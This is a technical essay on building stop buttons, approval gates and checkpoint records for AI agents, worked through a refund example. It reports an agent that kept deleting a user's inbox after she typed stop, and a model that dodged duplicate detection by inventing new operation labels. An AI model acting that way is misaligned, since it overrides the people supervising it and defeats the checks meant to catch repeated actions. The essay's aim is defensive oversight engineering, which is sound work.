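A stopped train endangers the one behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, the guard of a stopped train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner, and lay detonators on the rail to warn the next driver. Crews later got a simpler device, a wire that they clip across both rails. It makes the signalling system register the section as occupied, and the signals behind the train change to danger automatically.

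The clip is a good model for software. When a run stops, the harness can set a shared status that every other run checks before using the stopped run's results. Without this warning, the company's nightly accounting program might record the 80 unpaid refunds as paid, or another agent might keep resending a request that the stopped agent will never answer.

A stop also has to take account of the people it affects, so British train drivers may respond to an alarm by continuing to the next platform. The confusion at Holland Park happened again at Clapham Common in London in May 2023, when passengers raised the alarm and their train stood with two of its six cars in the tunnel. The doors stayed shut, and about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers climbed out by themselves. Perez concludes that the alarm had worked as designed but nobody told the passengers so. Similarly, customers who hear nothing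 after a refund run stops may file a second claim, and a clerk may pay it.

### How much to stop

ISO uses "span of control" for the section of machinery that an emergency stop covers. This span should normally be the whole machine, but a designer may divide it if stopping all linked machinery would create further hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. The operator must then be able to tell which section each button controls.

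Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, offers similar choices. Axios reports that an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. In the table, an agent identity is the account and credentials under which an agent works, and a fleet is all the agents a company runs.

| Scope of the stop | What ends | What carries on |
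|---|---|---|
| One tool, such as payments | New payments through that tool | The agent, which may tell customers that money is on its way or look for another way to pay |
| One run | New work on this batch | Payment orders already sent; the agent's other runs, including tomorrow's batch |
| One agent identity | New work in every run that uses its credentials | Payment orders already sent; agents with other credentials, even if they share the fault |
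| The whole fleet | New work by all the company's agents | Payment orders already sent; systems belonging to other companies |

It makes more sense to choose the narrowest scope that is sure to contain the fault, because a wider stop can be less safe. For example, if the fleet includes an agent that checks payments for fraud, stopping everything removes a protection that should keep running under ISO's principles. If nobody knows how far the fault extends, the supervisor can first stop all runs under the agent identity, then release each one after someone has checked it.

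An operator can limit the scope of a stop only if it has built a control for that scope. In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw two models from everyone because it had no narrower way to stop them. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, had gone only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, so the withdrawal took a tool away from people whose job was to protect other systems. The other, Claude Fable 5, had a narrower control for a different purpose. Perez describes classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, while other requests went through as usual.

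### Choosing the safe state before deployment

The designer first lists every effect the run can cause, including small ones such as a changed status in a database, and then marks each as reversible, compensable or irreversible. An effect is reversible if the company can restore the earlier condition by itself, compensable if the company can only offset it, perhaps with someone else's help, and irreversible if it can do neither. The marks may change with time. For example, an overpayment is easier to recover before the customer has spent it.

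Next, the designer goes through the run step by step and asks who would be harmed if it stopped there, which should include people who depend on work the run has not done yet. Perez imagines an agent that diverts power from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent would not restart the plants at once, and the population would have no other supply for days. California's bill S.B. 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

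Finally, the designer names the point where the run must end and the person or service that takes over. This is necessary even if the agent always obeys a stop command. Perez cites a proposal by Benavoli and colleagues for an agent that ranks obeying the stop command above every other goal. That design works only if the surrounding infrastructure can handle the change to a safe state.

In the refund batch, suppose that a worker handles each case in five steps.

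| Step | Mark | Result if work ceases just after it |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the sum | No effect | The customer waits |
| Reserve the case | Reversible | The reservation lapses and the customer waits |
| Send the payment order | Compensable | The reservation lapses and another worker may pay again |
| Record the payment | Reversible | The customer receives money without an explanation |
| E-mail the customer | Irreversible | No harm from stopping here |

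The worst place to stop is between sending the payment order and recording it. A worker that has not yet sent the order should stop without sending it, and its case should go to a list for clerks instead of back into the queue. If the worker has already sent the order, a separate program that can read payments but not make them should find out what happened and record it. The e-mail should stay unsent either way, because nobody can recall it once it is sent and it may state an amount ten times too high.

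A rule that workers always finish their current case would be wrong here. Each of the three cases in progress would be overpaid by nine times the amount due, so finishing them could cost the company as much as 27 normal refunds. Withdrawing any that are still unpaid would briefly delay those customers' refunds. If the fault had been in the e-mail program, finishing the payments would have been harmless, but the designer cannot know in advance which fault will occur. Withdrawing before payment is the better default because it does little harm whichever fault occurs.

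The 80 customers whose cases have not started still need their money. If a refund takes a clerk five minutes, one clerk can pay them all in 6 hours and 40 minutes. The clerks should work from the original claims, since the agent's sums may be wrong. The company also has to make sure it still has clerks who know how to do this, which becomes less certain the longer the agent has done the work. The run can be in its safe state before anyone starts recovering the overpayments already sent.

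The designer can now write the safe state as a list of conditions to check: neither the workers nor tomorrow's batch can send a payment, every payment order already sent has a recorded outcome, no more e-mails can go out, and a named clerk has the list of unpaid cases. The supervisor's screen should keep showing "stopping" until all of these conditions are met.

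## Making a stop reach every action

A stop has to reach more than the agent the supervisor is watching. A run may also have cases waiting in a queue, helper agents working on parts of the task, commands running in the background, and requests that an outside service has accepted but not yet carried out. If the stop misses any of these, the run can still have effects after the stop.

### From the button to the last payment

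In the refund batch, the button sends a message to a control program, which should record the time and immediately confirm receipt. The control program then signals the dispatcher to stop handing out cases. The dispatcher must also drop any cases scheduled for a retry, which are easy to overlook. The harness that Joshi examined treated a stop that arrived during the wait before a retry as a failure, so a program that automatically restarts failed jobs could restart the job the supervisor had just stopped.

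Next, the stop has to reach the workers. A harness can check for a stop once per step, which adds little overhead, but a tool call may start between two checks. Joshi instead proposes checking before every tool start and every new request to the model.

A worker may also have started sub-agents, which are helper agents with their own loops. Stopping the worker does not necessarily stop its sub-agents, so the harness has to keep a list of them. Joshi's harness stops the sub-agents too, and each one reports who stopped it.

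Tools can start other programs, which may keep running after the tool ends. The usual fix is to kill the whole process group, a set of programs that the operating system can end together. This loses any half-finished work and can fail if the timing is wrong. Joshi found that killing a run just after it had reserved its work, but before it was ready to respond to a kill signal, left its command running and the reservation in place.

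The last stage is outside the company's control. Once the payment service has accepted an order, the company can only look up the outcome or, if the service allows it, ask the service to cancel the order.

Other agents may meanwhile be using the faulty results. Zhan and colleagues found that none of the frameworks and protocols they compared could identify everything that had used a bad output. If the refund agent had passed its wrong sums to an accounting agent, somebody would have to trace those sums separately.

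### How much each delay costs

The number of suspect cases is the rate of work multiplied by the total delay:

suspect cases = rate × (detection delay + delivery delay)

For the refund batch, this gives 1.5 × (20 + 2) = 33 cases. Of these, 30 came during the 20 seconds before the supervisor pressed stop, and 3 came during the 2 seconds the stop took to reach the workers.

Halving the detection delay would spare 15 customers a wrong payment, while halving the delivery delay would spare one or two. The company should therefore work on detection first, for example with the limit on single payments described earlier. Once an automatic check finds the fault within a second, though, the detection delay accounts for only 1.5 wrong payments and the delivery delay for three.

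A delay in delivering the stop also matters more when the run is faster. With 60 workers instead of 3, the agent would handle 30 refunds a second, so the same 2-second delay would let 60 more cases start after the supervisor pressed the button.

### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, posted that her OpenClaw agent had been deleting her inbox and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes the screenshot she published. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands to delete mail. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and stopped it there.

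It is unclear how many e-mails Yue lost. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the number in the hundreds, but an AI system wrote that summary. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete e-mails. The sequence of events is known only from Yue's own posts and screenshot, though her account seems credible because she was publicising her own embarrassing mistake.

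Two safeguards failed. Yue had told the agent to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary to make room. The summary left out her instruction. An approval requirement shouldn't depend on the conversation history, because the harness may shorten it at any time.

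Yue's stop messages probably failed for a different reason. A later code change, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, shows that until then the program's stop command worked only when the whole message was "/stop", "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". None of Yue's messages matched. If she was running that version, they went to the model as ordinary conversation, although "stop" alone would have triggered the command.

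The change added fourteen phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". The release notes from OpenClaw (2026) also list "do not do that", so all three of Yue's orders should now work. But the program still looks for exact phrases, and OpenClaw's *FAQ* does not list "Stop deleting my e-mails". By default, a message like that only guides the run the next time the harness calls the model.

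The FAQ also tells users to ask the agent to kill commands it has left running in the background. Like Yue's messages, this works only if the agent obeys.

People without authorisation could also trigger the typed commands, according to GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026). A stranger could therefore halt someone else's agent with a phrase its owner might not have known.

### Five ways to deliver a stop

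Five common ways to stop an agent are typing an instruction, setting a flag (a shared value that the agent's code checks as it works), killing the program, revoking its credentials, and using a gate outside the agent.

| Method | What it can prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Typed instruction | Actions the model has not yet requested | Tool calls already under way, other workers, and actions the model requests anyway |
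| Flag | Work that starts after the next check | Actions begun since the last check, and tools that never check |
| Killing the program | Further work by that program | Requests already sent, programs it started elsewhere, and replacements that start automatically |
| Revoking credentials | New requests that need those credentials | Requests already accepted, access that remains valid until it expires, and effects that need no credentials |
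| Gate | Effects that have not yet received permission | Effects already released, and effects that do not pass through the gate |

A typed instruction is the weakest way to stop a run, because the model has to receive it, interpret it correctly and follow it. A typed request is still useful if ordinary program code recognises it before it reaches the model.

A flag suits an agent that is working normally, since each worker can finish or withdraw its current step. It can't stop a frozen worker, so the harness also needs to be able to kill workers.

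Revoking credentials works even if the company has lost track of which programs are running, as long as the payment service checks the credentials on every request. Some services accept a signed pass until it expires without checking whether it has been revoked, so these passes should last minutes rather than months. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* extends this idea to sub-agents. Each agent's permissions expire, and it can have only those that everyone above it in the chain also has, so when a parent's permission expires, its sub-agents lose it too.

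A gate acts just before an effect happens. If the supervisor's stop reaches the gate before the last three workers ask to pay, the gate can block all three payments, even though the workers have already started those cases. A gate is more precise than the other methods but takes more work to build.

### Four conditions for a stop that holds

Khan's *Stop Means Stop* is the most detailed test of these mechanisms discussed here. It is a preprint by a single author, who designed the tests, built a gate to fix the faults they exposed, and evaluated that gate. Khan judges a framework by four conditions:

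1. While a run is waiting for approval, no effect that the operator has put under control takes place.
2. A rejected action never happens.
3. Resuming a run does not repeat an effect that has already happened.
4. No effect happens after the caller has been told of a cancellation or timeout.

The first two can fail together through the sibling leak described earlier. Suppose the refund agent asks permission to make an unusually large payment and, in the same reply, calls a tool that e-mails the customer to say the money is on its way. The framework pauses the payment but sends the e-mail, because the e-mail has no approval step. If the supervisor then rejects the payment, the customer has already received a false promise. If the second call had been another payment, the money would have gone out while the supervisor was still reading the request.

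Khan tested six frameworks with scripted probes instead of a live model, so the results did not depend on what a model requested. In the table, "yes" means the fault occurred. LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph, and a thread is a separate line of execution within a program.

| Framework | Effect during an approval pause | Effect repeated on resuming | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a timeout |
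|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tool runs on its own thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on its own thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on its own thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on its own thread | No |
| CrewAI | Not applicable | Not tested | Yes | The effect happens, and only then does the caller learn of the timeout |

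CrewAI has no approval pause to test because human review comes only after a tool has run. In the other five, an effect had already happened during the pause, so rejection came too late to prevent it.

Whether cancelling works depends on details that an operator is unlikely to know. In LangGraph, it worked when the tool yielded control while waiting, but failed when the same tool ran on its own thread. In JavaScript, it failed either way, because the language cannot interrupt that kind of work once it has begun. The supervisor sees the same "cancelled" message in every case.

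Some of the frameworks show that these faults are avoidable. The ones that did not repeat any work when they resumed had kept a record of what was already completed. The OpenAI Agents SDK does not allow a time limit on a synchronous tool because it could not enforce the limit.

### Why a faster supervisor would not help

LangGraph works in steps. Everything that is ready to run starts together, and the next step begins when the current one is complete. An approval request prevents the next step from starting but doesn't interrupt the current one.

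To see how far the fault extends, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with three to eight tasks. In each workflow, one task asked for approval and one to three others had effects. All 577 effects in the same step as the approval request took place during the pause. None of the 331 effects in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval.

The early effect finishes before anyone can answer the request, so clicking "reject" sooner would make no difference. Khan varied the length of the pause from zero to two seconds, with 20 runs at each setting, and the effect occurred in every run.

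A designer can avoid this fault by placing every consequential action after the approval instead of in parallel with it. Khan argues more generally that when branches run at the same time and an approval request pauses only its own branch, either the other branches wait, their actions take effect despite the pause, or a separate component has to permit each effect. Making the other branches wait is simplest if speed matters little. A framework's supplier could also build the separate component into the framework, but a company that uses several frameworks would then need every supplier to do so.

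### How often live models cause the fault

An effect can escape the pause only if a model requests it alongside the action that needs approval. Khan ran four live models on three tasks that tend to produce this pattern, with 300 runs per model. In LangGraph, 215 of the 1,200 runs (about 18%) leaked an effect during the pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of the leaks, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26. DeepSeek's model never produced the pattern and had no leaks.

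Whenever a model produced the pattern, the effect took place. Newer models may produce it more or less often, but the framework would handle it the same way. When Khan routed the effects through a gate, none of the 1,200 runs leaked.

Khan chose the tasks to provoke the fault, so the 18% does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. The result was much milder on τ-bench, other researchers' benchmark of customer-service tasks for shops and airlines. GPT-4o and Claude made tool calls in 431 turns, and 71 of those turns contained an action that would need approval. None of the 71 also contained a harmless lookup. The models mostly gathered information first and then acted one step at a time.

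GPT-4o sometimes requested two or more consequential actions at once, in 9 of the 52 turns where it requested any. Claude never did. How often this happens seems to depend on the task, because GPT-4o combined the two actions in all 500 runs of another test, which used tasks such as publishing software and announcing it. Khan had again chosen these tasks because they needed two actions, but such tasks aren't unusual. The reference solutions for 45 of the benchmark's 115 shop tasks and 15 of its 50 airline tasks contain at least two consequential changes. Paying a refund and e-mailing the customer also takes two actions, so the designer of an agent that does both shouldn't rely on the lower rate.

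Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 reports of related failures. Five were about approvals on parallel branches, six about repeated work and two about cancellation. In one of the cancellation reports, a LlamaIndex task ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out. None of the 13 described an effect that occurred while a person was deciding. Users may not notice such an effect, or may blame the tool, so the lack of reports is weak evidence of how often it occurs.

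A related bug in LangGraph, reported by Khan, gives some independent support to the results on repeated work. A crash while the program was saving its progress could make it repeat an effect. Several other developers reproduced the bug on different computers.

### Changing the engine fixes one condition

A company might try to avoid these faults by moving its agent to a durable-execution engine, which records each completed step so that a program can resume after a crash. Khan tested Temporal, a well-known engine, under the same conditions.

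Temporal repeated nothing on resuming because it returned the recorded result. But an effect on a parallel branch still took place while another branch awaited approval, and an effect could also happen after the caller had learned of a timeout.

Cancellation worked if the task regularly reported that it was still running, because Temporal delivers the cancellation in reply to those reports. A task that sent no reports finished its work after the caller had received the cancellation. Temporal's behavior matches its documentation, which describes cancellation as cooperative and doesn't suggest that waiting in one branch pauses the others. A company that moved to Temporal for safer stops would still need something else to hold back payments.

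### How Khan's gate decides

Khan's gate, SoundGate, is a separate program. A short piece of code around each tool, called a wrapper, asks the gate for permission before the tool acts. The request contains a label for the run, an idempotency key for the effect, and a note of whether the effect needs approval. The gate then works through its checks in a fixed order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
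2. If it has already released this effect in this run, it refuses the repeat.
3. If a person has rejected the effect, it refuses.
4. If the effect needs approval, it holds the request until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it records the effect as released and lets the tool act.

When the supervisor stops the refund run, the gate marks the run as cancelled and drops any requests it is holding. A worker that missed the stop may keep calculating sums, but the gate refuses each payment it requests. The gate also refuses payments requested by replacement workers, provided they use the same run label. If the dispatcher starts them under a new label, the gate treats them as a new run and allows their payments.

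Every attempt at the same action needs the same key, such as "Refund for order 118". If a worker makes up a new key for each attempt, the gate cannot detect the repeat. The gate also compares keys only within one run, so it will not detect when tomorrow's batch pays a customer whom today's has already paid. The payment service therefore needs its own protection against repeats.

The gate cannot undo an action it has already allowed. If one of the last three workers received permission just before the stop, its payment may still go through. Some actions have two parts, such as reserving money on a customer's card and then collecting it. The wrapper has to request permission for each part, and if the gate refuses the second, someone still has to release the reserved money.

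A held request does not expire by itself, so if the approver has gone home, it waits indefinitely. This is safe but may leave a customer without money. Khan tested a separate timer that rejects the request after a set time. Rejecting the request is a much better default than letting the run carry on, as the timed pause described earlier does.

### What the gate costs and what it depends on

The gate takes little time. On Khan's workstation, a request and its answer took a median of 53 microseconds. If the gate writes its decision to disk before answering, so that the decision survives a crash, the typical time rises to about 7–11 milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds each, permission for a payment and an e-mail would add 20 milliseconds, or 1%, to a two-second refund case.

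Khan also checked whether the gate interfered with legitimate work by running 20 of the benchmark's shop tasks with and without it. The gate released all 20 changes the agent requested, adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. The median task took 37.3 seconds with the gate and 37.9 without. Eight tasks scored differently with the gate, three better and five worse. Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models. That is plausible, since the gate refused nothing, but 20 tasks are too few to rule out a small effect on success.

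Finding every tool that has an effect takes more work than writing Khan's wrapper, which is only 22 lines of Python and required no changes to any framework's code. The guarantee holds only if every effect passes through the gate. If a programmer forgets to wrap the e-mail tool, e-mails will still go out after a stop, and nothing on the supervisor's screen will show that they did.

The operating system can make this mistake visible. Khan restricted the tools' network access so that they could connect only to the gate. A forgotten tool then failed with an error the first time it tried to reach anything else. A programmer would probably discover that during testing rather than after a failed stop. The restriction does not cover effects that need no network, such as changing a file that another program reads. Khan blocked those by also restricting file access and communication between programs.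 These methods were tested only on Linux.

The wrapper also has to block the effect when it cannot reach the gate. Engineers call this failing closed, and here it means payments stop whenever the gate breaks down. CrewAI lets programmers run a check before each tool call, but Zhan and colleagues note that some errors in the check let the call go ahead. Delaying a refund is clearly less harmful than letting it through unchecked, but a hospital that used an agent to order urgent supplies would need a person ready to place the orders when the gate was down.

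Khan used mathematical proofs and exhaustive checks to test the gate's decision logic, and compared the running program with a model of that logic over 12 million operations. Khan found and fixed two bugs this way. These tests give good reason to trust the gate's answers about the requests it receives, but only the company can check whether it has sent the gate every request.

### A stop drill

A company can test its stop button in a rehearsal. For the refund agent, the rehearsal needs a test version of the payment service and fictional customers. Someone stops the run at awkward moments and compares the results with criteria written beforehand. The following drill combines Khan's conditions, Joshi's tests and the safe state chosen for the batch.

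| Situation when the supervisor presses stop | The drill passes if |
|---|---|
| Three workers are processing refunds | The stop reaches them within 2 seconds, and no more than 3 cases start after the button press |
| A payment request is under way | The screen shows "stopping" until the outcome is known, and no payment happens after it shows "stopped" |
| A worker is waiting to retry | The retry never happens, and the record shows a stop instead of a failure |
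| An approval request is open | The request closes, and approving it later has no effect |
| Sub-agents and background commands are running | All of them end, and the number stopped matches the number that were running |
| A worker has frozen | The harness kills it when the time limit expires |
| The gate is unreachable | No payment or e-mail goes out |
| Someone resumes the run afterwards | No earlier payment happens again |

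The 2 seconds and 3 cases come from the original incident. A company could set stricter figures, but it should choose them before the drill, or it will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets.

The person running the drill should count payments in the test service's records, because the harness may report a cancellation while the tool keeps running. The harness's own log can help find actions that have been lost track of. *Agentao* records an end event for every tool call that finishes, fails or is cancelled, so a start event without an end event points to such an action.

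If a stop and a payment are logged at the same millisecond, the log cannot show which came first. One of Joshi's tests treats a tied action as having happened after the stop, which may produce false failures but will not hide a real one. Numbering the events in a single sequence avoids the problem, as long as one component receives them all.

A single successful drill is weak evidence that a stop works. One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause. If a stop fails one time in ten, one drill has a 90% chance of missing the fault, and ten drills have a 35% chance of all missing it. It takes 29 drills to bring that chance below 5%. Running that many is easy when they are automated, so a company should automate most of its drills and vary when the stop happens each time.

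A few drills should still involve people. The supervisor should try to stop the run from wherever she would normally be, using her phone if that is how she watches it. If the agent accepts typed messages, several people should write whatever they would write in a panic, without seeing the list of accepted phrases. A good way to score these drills is to count the commands the agent issues after the halt message and record separately whether it mentions the halt, as *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) did in an experiment that sent halt messages to an agent partway through a task. An agent that replies "Understood, stopping now" and then sends another payment has failed the drill.

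The company should repeat the drill whenever it adds a tool or updates the framework. A new tool may bypass the gate, and Khan's results apply only to the framework versions tested, so an update could remove a fault or introduce one.

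## Recording the state of a stopped run

After the refund batch halts, clerks must pay the waiting customers, engineers must find the fault, and someone must decide whether the run may continue. They all depend on what the harness saved. Some of what they need exists only in the memory of programs that the harness is about to kill, so the company must decide in advance what to save and in what order.

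### What to save

| Item | In the refund run | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Task and instructions | The 200 claims, the rule for working out a refund, and any limits the supervisor set | Clerks can't tell what the agent should have done |
| Versions | The model, the harness and each tool, with their settings | Engineers may test a version without the fault |
| Conversation and memory | Every message and tool result, including text the harness has since summarised | The cause may lie in a message that no longer exists |
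| Position in the plan | The numbers of the 117 finished cases, the 3 in flight and the 80 not started | Clerks have to work it out from bank statements |
| Pending approvals | Each open request and the person who received it | A late click may approve something nobody wants any more |
| Permissions | Credentials, spending limits and expiry times | Nobody knows what the run could still do |
| Files | Working files, with a hash of each | Nobody can tell whether a file has changed since |
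| Open requests | Payment orders without a known outcome | The company may pay a customer twice or not at all |
| The stop | Who or what triggered it, when and why | Nobody can judge whether it was justified |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so a changed file gives a different code. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, uses hashes to check some of its restored checkpoints before a model continues from them. Its checkpoints also contain the restoration procedure.

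The supervisor shouldn't have to type a reason before the button works, since that would delay the stop. She can add it straight afterwards. She should write what she saw, such as "payments ten times the usual size", rather than her diagnosis, which may turn out to be wrong. The harness should log when she pressed the button and when the workers halted. The three in-flight cases started between those two times.

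The record of a stopped run must include the links between its items as well as the items themselves. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* that two records can contain the same calls, actions and authorisations and still require opposite answers about what a run may safely do next. For example, a restored request to "approve purchase 42" may refer to an approval somebody has already given, or it may need a new one. The wording doesn't show which, so the record has to connect each request to its action and its approval. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, likewise recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If engineers later traced the decimal fault to one settings file, they could use these links to list the payments that relied on it.

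Entries should also use exact values. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agent systems save and restore their work, found 1,357 references whose meaning depended on circumstances outside the saved state. The most common was "now", with 222 uses. If the refund agent writes "claims received today" in its notes, a clerk who opens them the next day will look at the wrong claims.

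The agent must not be able to edit this record. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets approval for the purchase and authorises payment to a supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to compare another supplier. The restored workspace doesn't show the approval or the payment, so only a record kept elsewhere can show that the school has already committed its money.

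### The order of work

A program that fails loses its volatile state, which is whatever it held only in memory. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, treats this as a basic assumption about failures. The same loss occurs when the harness kills a worker on purpose. A refund worker's memory might hold the only copy of a reply from the payment service, so the harness should copy that memory before it kills the worker.

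But copying takes time. If it took ten seconds and payments remained possible, the workers would start another 15 refunds and overpay by as much as 135 normal refunds. Containment therefore has to come first, preferably by a method that leaves the memory intact:

1. Stop the dispatcher and close the gate to new payments and e-mails.
2. Freeze the workers without ending them.
3. Copy their memory, the queue, the open approval requests and any messages waiting between programs.
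4. Kill the workers.
5. Look up the in-flight payments with the payment provider.
6. Copy the files, settings and logs that were already on disk.

This order works only if the program's effects can be blocked without stopping the program. There may be no gate that can block an agent from deleting customer records through direct disk access. If the agent can't be frozen either, the supervisor should kill it at once and accept the loss of evidence. The harness can limit that loss by writing every message and tool result to disk as the run proceeds, so that only the last few moments are held in memory alone.

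Containment also shouldn't depend on whether saving succeeds. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested a runtime (the software that carries out an agent's actions) that marks an action as complete only after saving evidence. When Xu made the saving fail at various points, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. Waiting for saved evidence makes sense when deciding what to report about a payment, but if the gate also stayed open until saving succeeded, a full disk could let the overpayments continue.

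### What different checkpoints contain

Many agent systems already save checkpoints, and a company may assume the latest one will serve as its record of a stopped run. Wu and colleagues sort these systems by whether they save the framework's own state, the files in a workspace or a whole machine. The table covers the five they examined most closely. Hermes is a general-purpose agent, Cline is a coding agent, and E2B rents out sandboxes, which are isolated cloud machines where agents can run programs.

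| System | What a checkpoint saves | When | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (framework) | Messages, intermediate results and the tasks due next | After every step, if the developer has switched saving on | Workspace files, running programs, and work in an unfinished step |
| CrewAI (framework) | Settings, inputs, finished tasks and the agents' memory | By default, when a task is complete | Workspace files, running programs, and work since the last saved task |
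| Hermes (files) | Project files | If switched on, before changing files or running a command it recognises as destructive | The conversation, running programs, files outside the project, and files over 10 MB |
| Cline (files) | All workspace files, tied to a point in the task history | By default, after file changes and terminal commands | Running programs, installed software, and files outside the workspace |
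| E2B (machine) | The sandbox's files and memory, including running programs | When the application requests it | Any framework state kept outside the sandbox |

None of them saves the outside world, which includes the payment provider's accounts and the customers' inboxes.

A checkpoint can miss recent changes because of when it was saved. Hermes saves before a change, and at most once per folder in each turn of the conversation, so its newest checkpoint lacks the newest changes. Anyone recording a stop also has to copy the current files. In LangGraph, a checkpoint can miss work done partway through a step. Wu and colleagues built an invoice workflow in which one step both submitted a payment and fetched the receipt. The payment went through but fetching the receipt failed, and the latest checkpoint still showed an approved invoice waiting for payment.

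E2B saves the most complete record of a run's state. Wu and colleagues restored one randomly chosen checkpoint from each of 347 runs per system and checked whether any task-relevant internal state came back different because the checkpoint had omitted it. This happened in 328 CrewAI runs, 300 LangGraph runs, 284 Cline runs and 254 Hermes runs, but in no E2B run. The experimenters helped E2B somewhat by taking a snapshot after every tool call, which it does not do by itself, but the results still fit what each system is designed to save.

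Taking a machine snapshot does not stop the run, though. E2B pauses the sandbox briefly to copy it, and then the original resumes. If the gate is still open, the refund agent will keep overpaying after the snapshot is saved.

Saving both a machine snapshot and the framework's state would be sensible for the refund run. Engineers can search the snapshot for the cause of the decimal error, while clerks will find the framework's list of finished and waiting tasks much easier to use.

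### Snapshots of several programs

The refund run has a dispatcher and three workers. Copying their states at slightly different moments can produce a combined record of a state the run was never in. Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), compare the problem to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. One photograph can't cover the whole sky, the photographers can't all take their pictures at the same instant, and the birds keep moving.

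Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint early in the run, just as the dispatcher is handing over case 60:

1. The harness copies worker A, which has nothing to do.
2. The dispatcher removes case 60 from its queue and sends it to worker A.
3. The harness copies the dispatcher, whose queue no longer contains case 60.

Neither copy contains the case, so if the company later works from them, that customer never receives a refund. With the opposite timing, the harness copies the dispatcher before it sends the case and copies worker A after the case arrives. Case 60 then appears in both copies, and the company may pay the refund twice. Chandy and Lamport show the same two errors with a single token that two programs pass back and forth. Badly timed recordings contain either no token or two.

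Their solution also records messages in transit. It uses a marker, a special message that has no effect on the work. Any program may begin by saving its own state. It then sends a marker on each of its outgoing channels before sending anything else. A program that receives a marker before it has saved its own state saves it immediately, then sends out markers in the same way. For each of its other incoming channels, it also saves the messages that arrive after it saved its state and before that channel's marker.

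In the example, worker A records its state as idle and sends a marker to the dispatcher, which has just sent case 60 to worker A. When the marker arrives, the dispatcher saves its queue without case 60 and sends a marker back. Messages arrive in the order the dispatcher sent them, so case 60 reaches worker A before the marker does. Worker A saves the case as a message in transit, so the combined snapshot contains it exactly once.

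The method needs channels that lose no messages and deliver them in order. It lets the programs keep working while they take the snapshot, but they don't need to during a stop, so the harness can freeze all four programs and copy the messages waiting between them. If the programs all run in one E2B sandbox, a single snapshot captures them together.

Files and conversations can become mismatched in the same way. Wu and colleagues found mismatched saved states in 489 of the 694 runs with Hermes and Cline, which handle files and conversations separately, and in none of the runs with the other three systems.

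### Recording a payment before sending it

These snapshots don't include the payment provider, so restoring a checkpoint does not change its accounts. Elnozahy and colleagues give the example of a cash machine, which can't recover money it has already dispensed. A system therefore has to make sure it can recover its current state before it sends anything to the outside world. Researchers call this the output-commit problem.

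If an agent resumes from a checkpoint taken just before a payment, the model may calculate a different amount. The harness should therefore save the exact request in an intent record containing the case number, recipient, amount, idempotency key, authorisation and time. It has to write this record to disk before sending the request, because a record in memory can be lost if the worker stops.

The status in this record matters too. Wu and colleagues tested 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and forced a failure between each action and the record of its completion. When the workflow acted first and recorded completion afterwards, recovery went wrong in 90 cases, typically because the workflow repeated an action. When it recorded completion first, recovery went wrong in 93, because it could skip an action that had never happened. These rates are high because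 the experimenters placed every failure at the worst moment, but changing the order didn't help. An intent record avoids both errors by marking the payment as "about to pay", so that whoever recovers the run knows to find out what happened before doing anything else.

The harness should also choose the idempotency key, since models don't reliably reuse one. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, ran a pilot in which a model labelled its own operations. Their software flagged three repeats of finished work as conflicts, and the model avoided each conflict by making up a new label. The pilot covered only 17 episodes and one small model.

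Another option is to compute the key from the action's details. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) combines the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a rounded time. For refunds, the key changes if the agent retries just after the rounded time changes or works out a slightly different sum, and the provider may then pay again. Matching actions by content can also mistake necessary actions for duplicates. When Trofimov and Novikov applied it to recorded shopping runs, it would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 recoveries that did harm, but in 30 runs it would also have matched repeated actions that the task required. A key based on the company's own case number avoids these problems as long as each case needs only one refund.

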